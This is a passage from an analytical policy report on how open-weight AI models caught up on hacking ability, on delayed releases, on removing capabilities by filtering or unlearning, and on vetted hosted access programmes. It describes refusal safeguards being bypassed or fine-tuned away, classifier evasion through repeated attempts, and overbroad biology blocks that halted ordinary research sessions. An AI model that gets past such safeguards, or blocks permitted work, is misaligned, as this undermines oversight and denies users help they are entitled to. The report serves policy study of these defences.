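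Kimi K3 completed the whole range once in ten attempts. No model had done so before Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), so the lag measured by first success was less than four months. But by July the best hosted models were completing the range six or seven times in ten, so the lag would be longer if measured by reliability.

The choice of test can hide a gap altogether. Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, and that some comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring all models with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Testing can also exaggerate a gap. AISI made no special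 effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

All these figures describe the past. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### The December test

One open-weight model has since come close. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's next model, whose weights came out in November, with a hosted model that Anthropic released in June. AISI used three new ranges with stronger defences than its earlier ones and concluded that the lag "has broadly held".

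In UK tests, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in two (Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest test, although two newer OpenAI models had.

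Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the two. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with about 3% to 56%. The result shows that an open-weight model can now carry out such attacks, but the test could have missed a fairly large difference in reliability between the models.

Each successful attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success, which is still very little. But the networks had no human defenders, and AISI cautions that success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

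AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison but used Kimi as released, according to Faisal (2026) in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. Kimi refused no requests. It matched Mythos 5 even though Moonshot had cut hacking data before release, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

### What closes the gap

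Developers could do much of the catching up without copying. GPT-5.5 almost matched Mythos Preview within a month, completing The Last Ones in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos Preview. OpenAI is unlikely to have built it in response in so short a time. Z.AI, in its model card *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and admits that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.AI had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but, according to DeepLearning.AI, had not intended it to improve so much at exploiting them.

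As costs fall, attackers can partly make up for a weaker model's lower success rate by running it more often. In AISI's July tests, a long run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If a model succeeded 3% of the time, 71 independent attempts would have a nearly 90% chance of producing at least one success. But extra attempts don't help with a step that the model can never do, and they are risky on a live network where failures raise alarms.

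The third explanation is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distillation on an "industrial scale".

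In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that the US government considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several.

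The answer affects how long withholding works. If distillation is the main cause, competitors can copy part of a hosted model's capability from its answers, and providers could lengthen the lag by detecting customers who collect those answers in bulk. If the main cause is independent progress, providers could do little to lengthen it. The cyber results don't settle the question. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. That would make sense if the hosted models had refused to write exploits, leaving no examples to copy. GLM-5.3's later gains in exploits would then need another source, but Z.AI has not disclosed the data behind them.

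### Z.AI's two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because of the model's cyber capabilities. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia later wrote Z.AI's risk framework with the company, so it is not a neutral observer.

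Z.AI planned to strengthen its controls while its security partners evaluated the model (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems work only while Z.AI or another willing company hosts the model.

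Z.AI, working with Chinese security teams, had also used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, according to news.baeke.info (2026). At the time of the announcement, it had disclosed 53 and was keeping the other 2,383 secret.

GLM-5.3's weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Two weeks may be enough time to test a model, but it is too short to fix most software flaws. Maintainers who learned of a flaw on 14 August would normally have had until 12 November to fix it before the finder published the details, and by then the weights had been public for 76 days.

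The refusals were also easy to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but their result fits the general finding that refusals in published weights are weak.

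### What a delay can buy

Mythos 5 appeared in June and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about 150 days later. If maintainers take the full 90 days to patch a flaw and users take another 45 to install the update, the repair takes 135 days, so only flaws found in the first 15 days would be repaired before the weights appeared. The table repeats this calculation for other delays, and for maintainers who need only two weeks, the average for serious flaws under Project Glasswing.

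| Delay | Days left to search if repair takes 135 days | Days left to search if repair takes 59 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (GLM-5.3) | 0 | 0 |
| 120 days (about four months) | 0 | 61 |
| 150 days (Mythos 5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 15 | 91 |
| 210 days (about seven months) | 75 | 151 |

If a capability stays withheld for only the shortest period in AISI's estimate, slow maintainers could not repair even a flaw found on the first day in time. Halving the repair time would often help more than withholding the capability for another month, although Glasswing's backlog suggests that halving it would be difficult.

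A delay also can't protect against flaws that defenders find after the weights are public. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent Firefox releases. Mozilla had published fixes for flaws in these releases but had not yet delivered them to users. With about $1,000 of computing power, the model worked out the flaws from the fixes and exploited them on its own. Attackers could use every later fix in the same way unless software makers deliver updates sooner.

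Viruses and opinions have no equivalent of a patch, but delay may still help. Its value has two parts, the harm avoided while the weights are unavailable and any lasting reduction from defences built in the meantime:

value of delay = r × D + f × r × Y

Here r is the added harm per year, D is the delay in years, f is the share of later harm that the new defences prevent, and Y is the number of years the model would otherwise matter. With the invented figures from the comparison of capabilities, r is $20 million for cyberattacks and $10 billion for synthesis. A delay of 150 days makes D 0.41. Suppose also that Y is 2, and that f is 0.25 for cyberattacks, because patches prevent a quarter of the later harm, and 0 for synthesis, because biological defences do not improve.

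| | Harm avoided during the delay | Harm prevented afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | $8.2 million | $10 million | $18.2 million |
| Dangerous synthesis | $4.1 billion | $0 | $4.1 billion |

For cyberattacks, more than half of the benefit of a delay comes from repairs, so the delay loses most of its value if nobody uses it for patching. For synthesis, the benefit comes entirely from postponing the danger, and the full risk begins when the weights become available. The total benefit is still far larger for synthesis because the possible harm is far greater, although this estimate depends on the same doubtful inputs as before. Five months might be enough to improve some checks on DNA orders, but Amodei expects a defence against an engineered virus to take years.

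Biological capabilities may not have the same five-month lag. AISI says that its cyber results support no conclusions about other capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags that vary by measure, from four months for general ability to about seven for a visual test on furniture assembly.

For disinformation, when a delay ends matters more than how long it lasts. Most persuasive effects fade within months, so a delay that ends the day after an election could prevent nearly all of a model's influence on the result. An equally long delay that ends two weeks before the vote might prevent little. Platforms could use the time to get better at detecting fake accounts. However, small open-weight models already persuade people fairly well, so withholding a stronger model would not delay much.

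### When others publish anyway

Some people conclude from the short lag that withholding is pointless. If a capability will be public within months whatever one company does, they argue, withholding it mainly deprives honest users of a useful tool. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert called it another step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities, in a post quoted by the website traeai. Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best hosted models in 2027.

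Defenders are among those users. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders.

The lag exists partly because the companies with the strongest models withhold their weights, and the argument that withholding is pointless leaves this out. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had the model on the same day as Project Glasswing's partners. Instead, the partners had several months to search for flaws. The argument is stronger for a company that is behind, because withholding its model delays access only until another developer publishes an equivalent, however far ahead the hosted models are.

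Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 68 days after Z.AI published GLM-5.3. If Z.AI had withheld GLM-5.3's weights permanently, it might have delayed public access to comparable abilities by only about ten weeks. This rough estimate assumes that Moonshot would have released the same model anyway and that the two models are equally useful to attackers. Since Moonshot deliberately reduced its model's ability to write exploits, the delay for that skill could have been longer.

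A ten-week delay is a modest gain for one company that would bear the commercial cost alone. But if every open-weight developer publishes for that reason, the lag stays short. If Z.AI and Moonshot had both held back, the delay would have lasted until a third developer caught up. One company's restraint is therefore worth more when its closest competitors are also willing to wait.

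## Releasing weights with the capability removed

A developer can try to remove a dangerous capability from a model and release the weights, rather than withhold the whole model. If the removal works, legitimate users keep most of the benefits of open weights and misusers gain little, even if nobody monitors how the model is used. The developer has to show that the capability is gone, because training can hide a capability without removing it.

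### Why a refusal is not a removal

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites an argument that this safety training often acts as a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. For example, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss and brought out biological knowledge that the released model had refused to share.

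A capability counts as removed only if the model still lacks it after someone has trained it to stop refusing. Even then, a user can try to retrain the model on the missing material. Casper and colleagues point out that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make retraining take more effort than it is worth. Tamper resistance measures how well a safeguard withstands such retraining.

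### Three approaches

A developer can filter documents about the dangerous subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The developer has to decide to do this before training begins, and may find out that the filter was too weak only at the end of a very expensive training run.

In unlearning, the developer adjusts a finished model's weights until it does badly on the unwanted subject, while trying to preserve everything else. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern whenever it processes the unwanted material. This costs far less than training a new model, but it is easy to reverse. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples was enough to reverse it.

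The third approach is to train the model to resist retraining. The developer simulates a misuser's attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of examples, but when other teams attack them, even the best last only several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Most were also trained against only a narrow range of attacks.

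### The Deep Ignorance study

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest public evidence for filtering training data. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on the full data and others on filtered versions.

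A simple program first searched every document for terms taken from about 24,000 scientific papers on biology with possible weapons uses. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small AI classifier then selected which of the rest to exclude. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, 8% to 9% of the total.

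The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of material the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid an unlearning method the team tested for comparison.

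The team found no loss of general ability in tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology. They caution that removing so much data might have effects that standard tests miss. The unfiltered model was also fairly weak. The team stopped training it once it scored 50% on a multiple-choice biology test where guessing would score 25%, so filtering had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model.

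Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding unlearning to the filtering made it harder for the models to use supplied information, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text.

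O'Brien and colleagues argue that this weakness matters less than it seems, because someone who can search for the right document could read it themselves. But finding and explaining documents is much of what a novice needs from a model. In Scale AI's trial, most of the models' advantage seemed to disappear when both groups received the relevant paper. A filtered model with a search tool might still provide some of that help. Casper and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether a large model without knowledge of a subject searches worse than one with that knowledge.

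The resistance also looks weaker when measured in money rather than steps. The full attack took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 if each rented for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands, and expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The dataset and tests they used, which other researchers had built, cost more than $200,000 to make. The need for such data would stop most non-experts, but a capable team needs to collect it only once and can then share the altered model.

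The team also added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping the model would learn errors in place of facts. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often improved the filtered models' scores.

### Evidence from 2026

No published study seems to have repeated the experiment on a larger language model. The closest work uses smaller models and harmless subjects.

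Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. They filtered out individual words and phrases, so a mostly harmless document could stay in the training data. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with about one 7,000th of the computing power. To match a model trained with whole-document filtering, it would need about one 30th. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on science and humanities subjects outside biology.

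The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for leading models. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, models with word-level filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the other questions.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a form of unlearning during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. These are the results for their largest model, with about a billion parameters.

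| Method | Retraining needed (tokens) | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 100,000 | 1 |
| Filtering whole documents, then unlearning | 150,000 | 1.5 times |
| Filtering words and phrases | 230,000 | 2.2 times |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20 times |

Even after a twentyfold improvement, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data, and far less than the 300 million tokens that the Deep Ignorance models withstood. The studies used different subjects and models of different sizes, but they also measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, which may require little more than learning the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked models about specific facts. A developer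 could therefore make the same safeguard look strong or weak by choosing the test.

Suppression also made the model much worse at medical questions, somewhat worse at biology and only slightly worse at other subjects. A developer who removed knowledge of dangerous viruses should likewise expect the model to get worse mainly at related subjects, which would affect vaccine researchers more than most users.

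The developers of Evo 2, a specialised biological model trained on DNA, left viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that later fine-tuning on such genomes improved some abilities that could be misused. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can say how much protection the filter provided.

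Evidence from large language models is scarce and less encouraging. Casper and colleagues cite the gpt-oss study as a case where filtering was ineffective, and suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, which developers rarely publish. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the Deep Ignorance models, so applying the favourable results to it is a long extrapolation.

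### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried a partial removal on a leading open-weight model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. During that training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's summary of the company's explanation, some of the skill came from security material in the mid-training data, a selection of text that a model learns from between pretraining and post-training, and the rest came from security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

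Moonshot removed the security data from both stages but kept the general coding tasks. It announced the change on 24 October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), and the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

The company measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as Linux and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to run code of its choice despite the program's defences. Within three attempts, a version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%.

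The drop was probably so small because writing an exploit is mostly programming. General coding tasks teach a model to read unfamiliar code, work out how a program uses memory, and keep testing and correcting its own work. Anthropic's Mythos Preview became very good at exploits without any training on security tasks, so removing such tasks probably would not eliminate the skill. Moonshot also left pretraining unchanged, so whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security there remained. Maier notes that the released model is still much better at exploits than K3. The extra training therefore added more of this skill than the removal took away.

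The design of the test may hide part of the effect. When a model solves 90% of the tasks, its score can't rise much further, however strong it is, and allowing three attempts lets a weaker model recover from failures. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%. On the same assumptions, though, the released model would need only five attempts to do better than the other version did in three. A misuser could easily make two more attempts, at least when working on a private copy of the program.

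The drop could also be partly due to chance. The test may have had as few as 21 tasks, since the two percentages would fit one version solving 19 and the other 17. Whatever the test's size, the comparison covers only the model as released, so it does not show how quickly a user could restore the lost skill through retraining. Few users would need to, though, because the model still solves 81% of the tasks.

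### Moonshot's release rule

Moonshot says that open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability. By its account, K3.1 Pro meets this rule because it is weaker than closed models that came out three or more months earlier. Moonshot adds that defenders can use downloadable models to check old code that rarely gets a security review, and that capabilities should spread gradually.

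The rule is valuable because it would stop an open-weight developer from being the first to release a new level of hacking ability. If every such developer followed it, defenders would always have some warning. Outside tests give the rule some support, since the UK's AI Security Institute found K3.1 Pro comparable to a hosted model released about five months earlier.

The rule's main weakness is that it compares Moonshot's weights with hosted models, whose safeguards keep most users from accessing their full hacking skills. An open-weight model with equal skills gives everyone access to them without those safeguards. A model can therefore comply with the rule and still be the most dangerous one that anyone can download. A comparison with existing open-weight models would show that added risk.

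The rule also sets no upper limit on capability. Each advance in hosted models would permit an equally capable open-weight release three months later, whether or not defenders were ready. Three months would be too short for slow maintainers to repair even a flaw found on the first day. A better rule would bar release at a fixed level of ability, such as reliably writing exploits for unpatched flaws, and would measure that ability after the model had been retrained.

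### Prospects for the three capabilities

Biology is the most promising case for removal. Detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens comes from a small part of the training data, and a model is unlikely to work out precise facts it has never seen. O'Brien and colleagues think this is why filtering worked for biology when earlier attempts to filter out toxic language had less durable results. The filter probably has to cover a broad field, because Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole scientific domains has worked better than filtering niche topics. A developer may have to give up much legitimate virology to remove a small amount of dangerous knowledge.

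There is less evidence for chemical agents. Rathi and Radford cite one earlier study that filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but the retraining experiments described here all concern biology or medicine. Much of the knowledge needed to make a toxic chemical is also ordinary chemistry, so it may be harder to separate out than material on specific pathogens.

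Exploit writing is a much poorer candidate for removal. Defenders need the same skill, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for. Casper and colleagues list separating attack from defence as an open question, and Moonshot's experience suggests that removing only material labelled as security leaves most of the skill in place. A developer could remove far more code from the training data, but few people would want the resulting model.

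The ability to persuade may be impossible to separate from the ability to explain, because models do both mainly by supplying relevant claims. Persuasion also has no special vocabulary for a filter to find. Nobody seems to have tried to remove the ability to persuade from a model, and doing so would achieve little because small open-weight models that persuade people fairly well are already public.

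### What an outside assessor should ask for

A developer's own tests are not enough, since outside teams have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong to their inventors. Before accepting that a developer has removed a capability, an assessor should ask for the following:

1. Results from the same test for two versions of the model, with and without the removal, including the number of tasks and attempts. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing such a comparison, which few developers do.
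2. A description of the data removed, the stage at which the developer removed it, and the errors the filter made. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering but gave no precise details.
3. Scores after malicious fine-tuning and after retraining on ordinary data, along with the amount of data, computing power and money each took.
4. Tests of other ways to alter the model. In the Deep Ignorance study, an attack on the model's internal activity raised its multiple-choice scores even though the filter had withstood retraining.
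5. Tests with search tools and relevant documents, compared with what a person could do using the same documents alone.
6. Questions that the model can't answer by guessing. On the biology test used in the Deep Ignorance study, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the team had to remove many of the questions.
7. Scores on neighbouring subjects, to show what legitimate users would lose.
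8. The level of ability that remains, compared with existing open-weight models and with a limit set before testing. A model that still solves 81% of exploit tasks has a reduced capability, but the developer has not removed it.

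## Hosted access for vetted users

A provider that hosts a model can leave a dangerous capability in the model, block it for the public, and unblock it for people whose identity and work the provider has checked. This is most useful for exploit writing, which Moonshot found hard to separate from ordinary programming. Anthropic has run such a programme since April 2026, and OpenAI has similar ones.

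### From Project Glasswing to Fable and Mythos

Anthropic chose about 50 initial partners for Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. It gave them access to Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), a software developer without access, called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

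On 22 May Anthropic said it had not released the model more widely because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. Eighteen days later it judged its new safeguards good enough and launched one model as two products. It released Fable 5 to the public with the safeguards on, and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in a recent test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows, an example of what the safeguards are meant to prevent.

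Later that month, a reported way around the safeguards led to a US export order, and Anthropic suspended both models. They were back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic may have released Fable too early, but it could still withdraw and repair the model.

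### What the public version blocks

Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request or answer, an older and less capable Opus model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback and tells the user when it happens.

The biology classifier learns from written rules about which subjects to allow. It has a deliberate safety margin, so it also blocks some questions that are very probably harmless. At launch, the margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the wide margin, arguing that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that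 users found the blocking frustrating and that some had sessions stop mid-task.

Anthropic has since narrowed the blocks twice. In August it rewrote the biology rules, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. In September it let the public use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, this cut cybersecurity interventions per session by about 60% for users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Exploit writing, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and professional research in the life sciences still went to Opus.

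These figures do not show how often the classifiers are wrong. Anthropic appears not to have published the share of harmless requests that the classifiers block. The launch figure, fewer than 5% of sessions, includes both correct and mistaken blocks. Part of the 60% fall came from allowing a task Anthropic used to forbid, rather than from better accuracy. Anthropic also doesn't count it as an error when a vaccine researcher's routine question about a virus goes to Opus, because it intends to block virology.

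Most people whom a classifier flags are probably harmless. Suppose classifiers flag 4% of a million sessions, and 100 of the million are malicious. Even if the classifiers catch all 100, the other 39,900 flagged sessions are harmless, so only one flagged session in 400 involves misuse. A provider therefore can't sensibly ban someone for a single flag and has to look for patterns over time.

For that purpose, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, except that of customers with an exemption. It says it uses these records only for safety, logs all staff access to them, and almost always deletes them afterwards. The records also help to detect people who get past the classifiers. If a classifier stops a technique 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, but also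 leaves about 99 blocked requests in the records.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a count of the misuse its safeguards have caught. The public evidence is limited to tests and individual cases, such as the network of political personas that Anthropic banned in 2025. Before Fable 5's launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. These tests suggest that the safeguards are hard to beat, but they don't measure how many people attempt misuse or how many succeed undetected.

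### How Anthropic vets users

By late May Anthropic had begun the Cyber Verification Program, which let security professionals use its public models with fewer blocks. In July the programme was still free and covered Opus and Sonnet models. Since October it has included Mythos and has had three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
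|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

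An individual applicant describes their security work and shows a government identity document, sometimes with a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access also requires evidence of skill and good standing. A testing firm can show this with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and a recent client reference or similar document. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation. Members of Project Glasswing moved to this level without a new review.

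Each level of approval lifts only the corresponding cybersecurity blocks. Some uses, including extortion, election interference and attacks that destroy data on a large scale, stay off limits to everyone. In an approval email from September, Anthropic (2026) told a member that ransomware development would stay blocked whatever their status, and offered a form for reporting wrongly blocked work. Members may use the model only on their own organisation's systems or for independent research into security flaws. Selling security work to clients requires separate approval.

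Biology has its own scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives researchers a version of Mythos with biology safeguards designed for professional work. The other safeguards stay in place, so an approved biologist doesn't also get help with writing exploits. Approval for security work is separate and brings no extra help with viruses. Anthropic enrolled the first participants by September, in partnership with the US government, and by November organisations could apply.

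Members of the cyber programme must normally let Anthropic keep records of their use, and people review what the automated systems flag. Exceptions weaken this oversight. Some organisations are exempt and leave no records with Anthropic. A new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will store the records on the customer's own cloud infrastructure, and by default the customer will carry out any human review. That protects trade secrets, but it is a poor defence against misuse by the customer or by the employee who reviews the records.

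Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its rules. If an organisation exceeds its number of approved users on Anthropic's developer platform, even by mistake, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back within the limit.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher levels of access for people willing to prove more about their work (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* set out three levels in mid-2026. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and approved defenders got it with fewer blocks on tasks such as analysing malicious software. A smaller group could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for specialised work such as penetration testing, but buying a contract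 did not guarantee access to it.

OpenAI's rules resemble Anthropic's in most respects. Individuals and organisations can apply, some blocks remain after approval, and members may test only systems that they own or have permission to test. However, OpenAI forbids members to use the access for customers, whereas Anthropic lets approved firms do so if their own staff operate the model. Since 1 September, OpenAI has also required individual members to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, or return to the standard level of access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

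OpenAI gives trusted access for biology only to organisations, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists the conditions. The research has to fit the institution's mission, and the institution has to name someone who watches for insider threats and oversees how staff use the access. The institution must also report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model, has a separate application.

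These conditions leave much of the monitoring to the institution. This makes sense in biology because a university can check whether a researcher's questions match an approved project, while OpenAI sees only the questions. But the university may be slow to report its own staff.

### Who is left out

Schneier and Lie's complaint that fifty large companies can't replace a whole research community was fair in April but is less so now. Open-source maintainers and independent researchers can apply for Defense Access, and anyone can use Fable to search for flaws without applying. Defenders outside the programmes also benefit when a partner fixes software they use. Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered governments with small budgets up to $15 million in credits, with awards of up to $100,000 for smaller state, local, tribal and territorial bodies in the United States.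 The full $15 million would cover 150 awards of $100,000.

None of this helps poorer countries much. The credits are for American governments, and in September only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to add foreign partners. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that the company also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic could therefore refuse a foreign hospital because of its location, even if its staff are honest. Both the hospital and anyone attacking it could still download an open-weight model.

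Hosted access also leaves a gap for academics who study attacks. Individuals can't get Red Team Access, and Anthropic's list of suitable evidence describes in-house testing teams, security firms and government teams, but not university laboratories. A university may apply as an organisation, but a small research group would struggle to show that it runs a testing team. Foerster likewise observes that academics who study attacks find it hard to get special access.

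Even people who seem to qualify can fail the checks. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes being turned down after passing the identity check. Support staff said they could do nothing. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. This is one anonymous account, and the writer suspected a software fault, but it shows why applicants need someone to appeal to. In biology, OpenAI acknowledged in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

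### Who decides

Both companies can refuse or remove users at their discretion. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those organisations may pass the capability on. OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which probably favours well-known firms. Competitors of either company would have reason to worry about such broad criteria.

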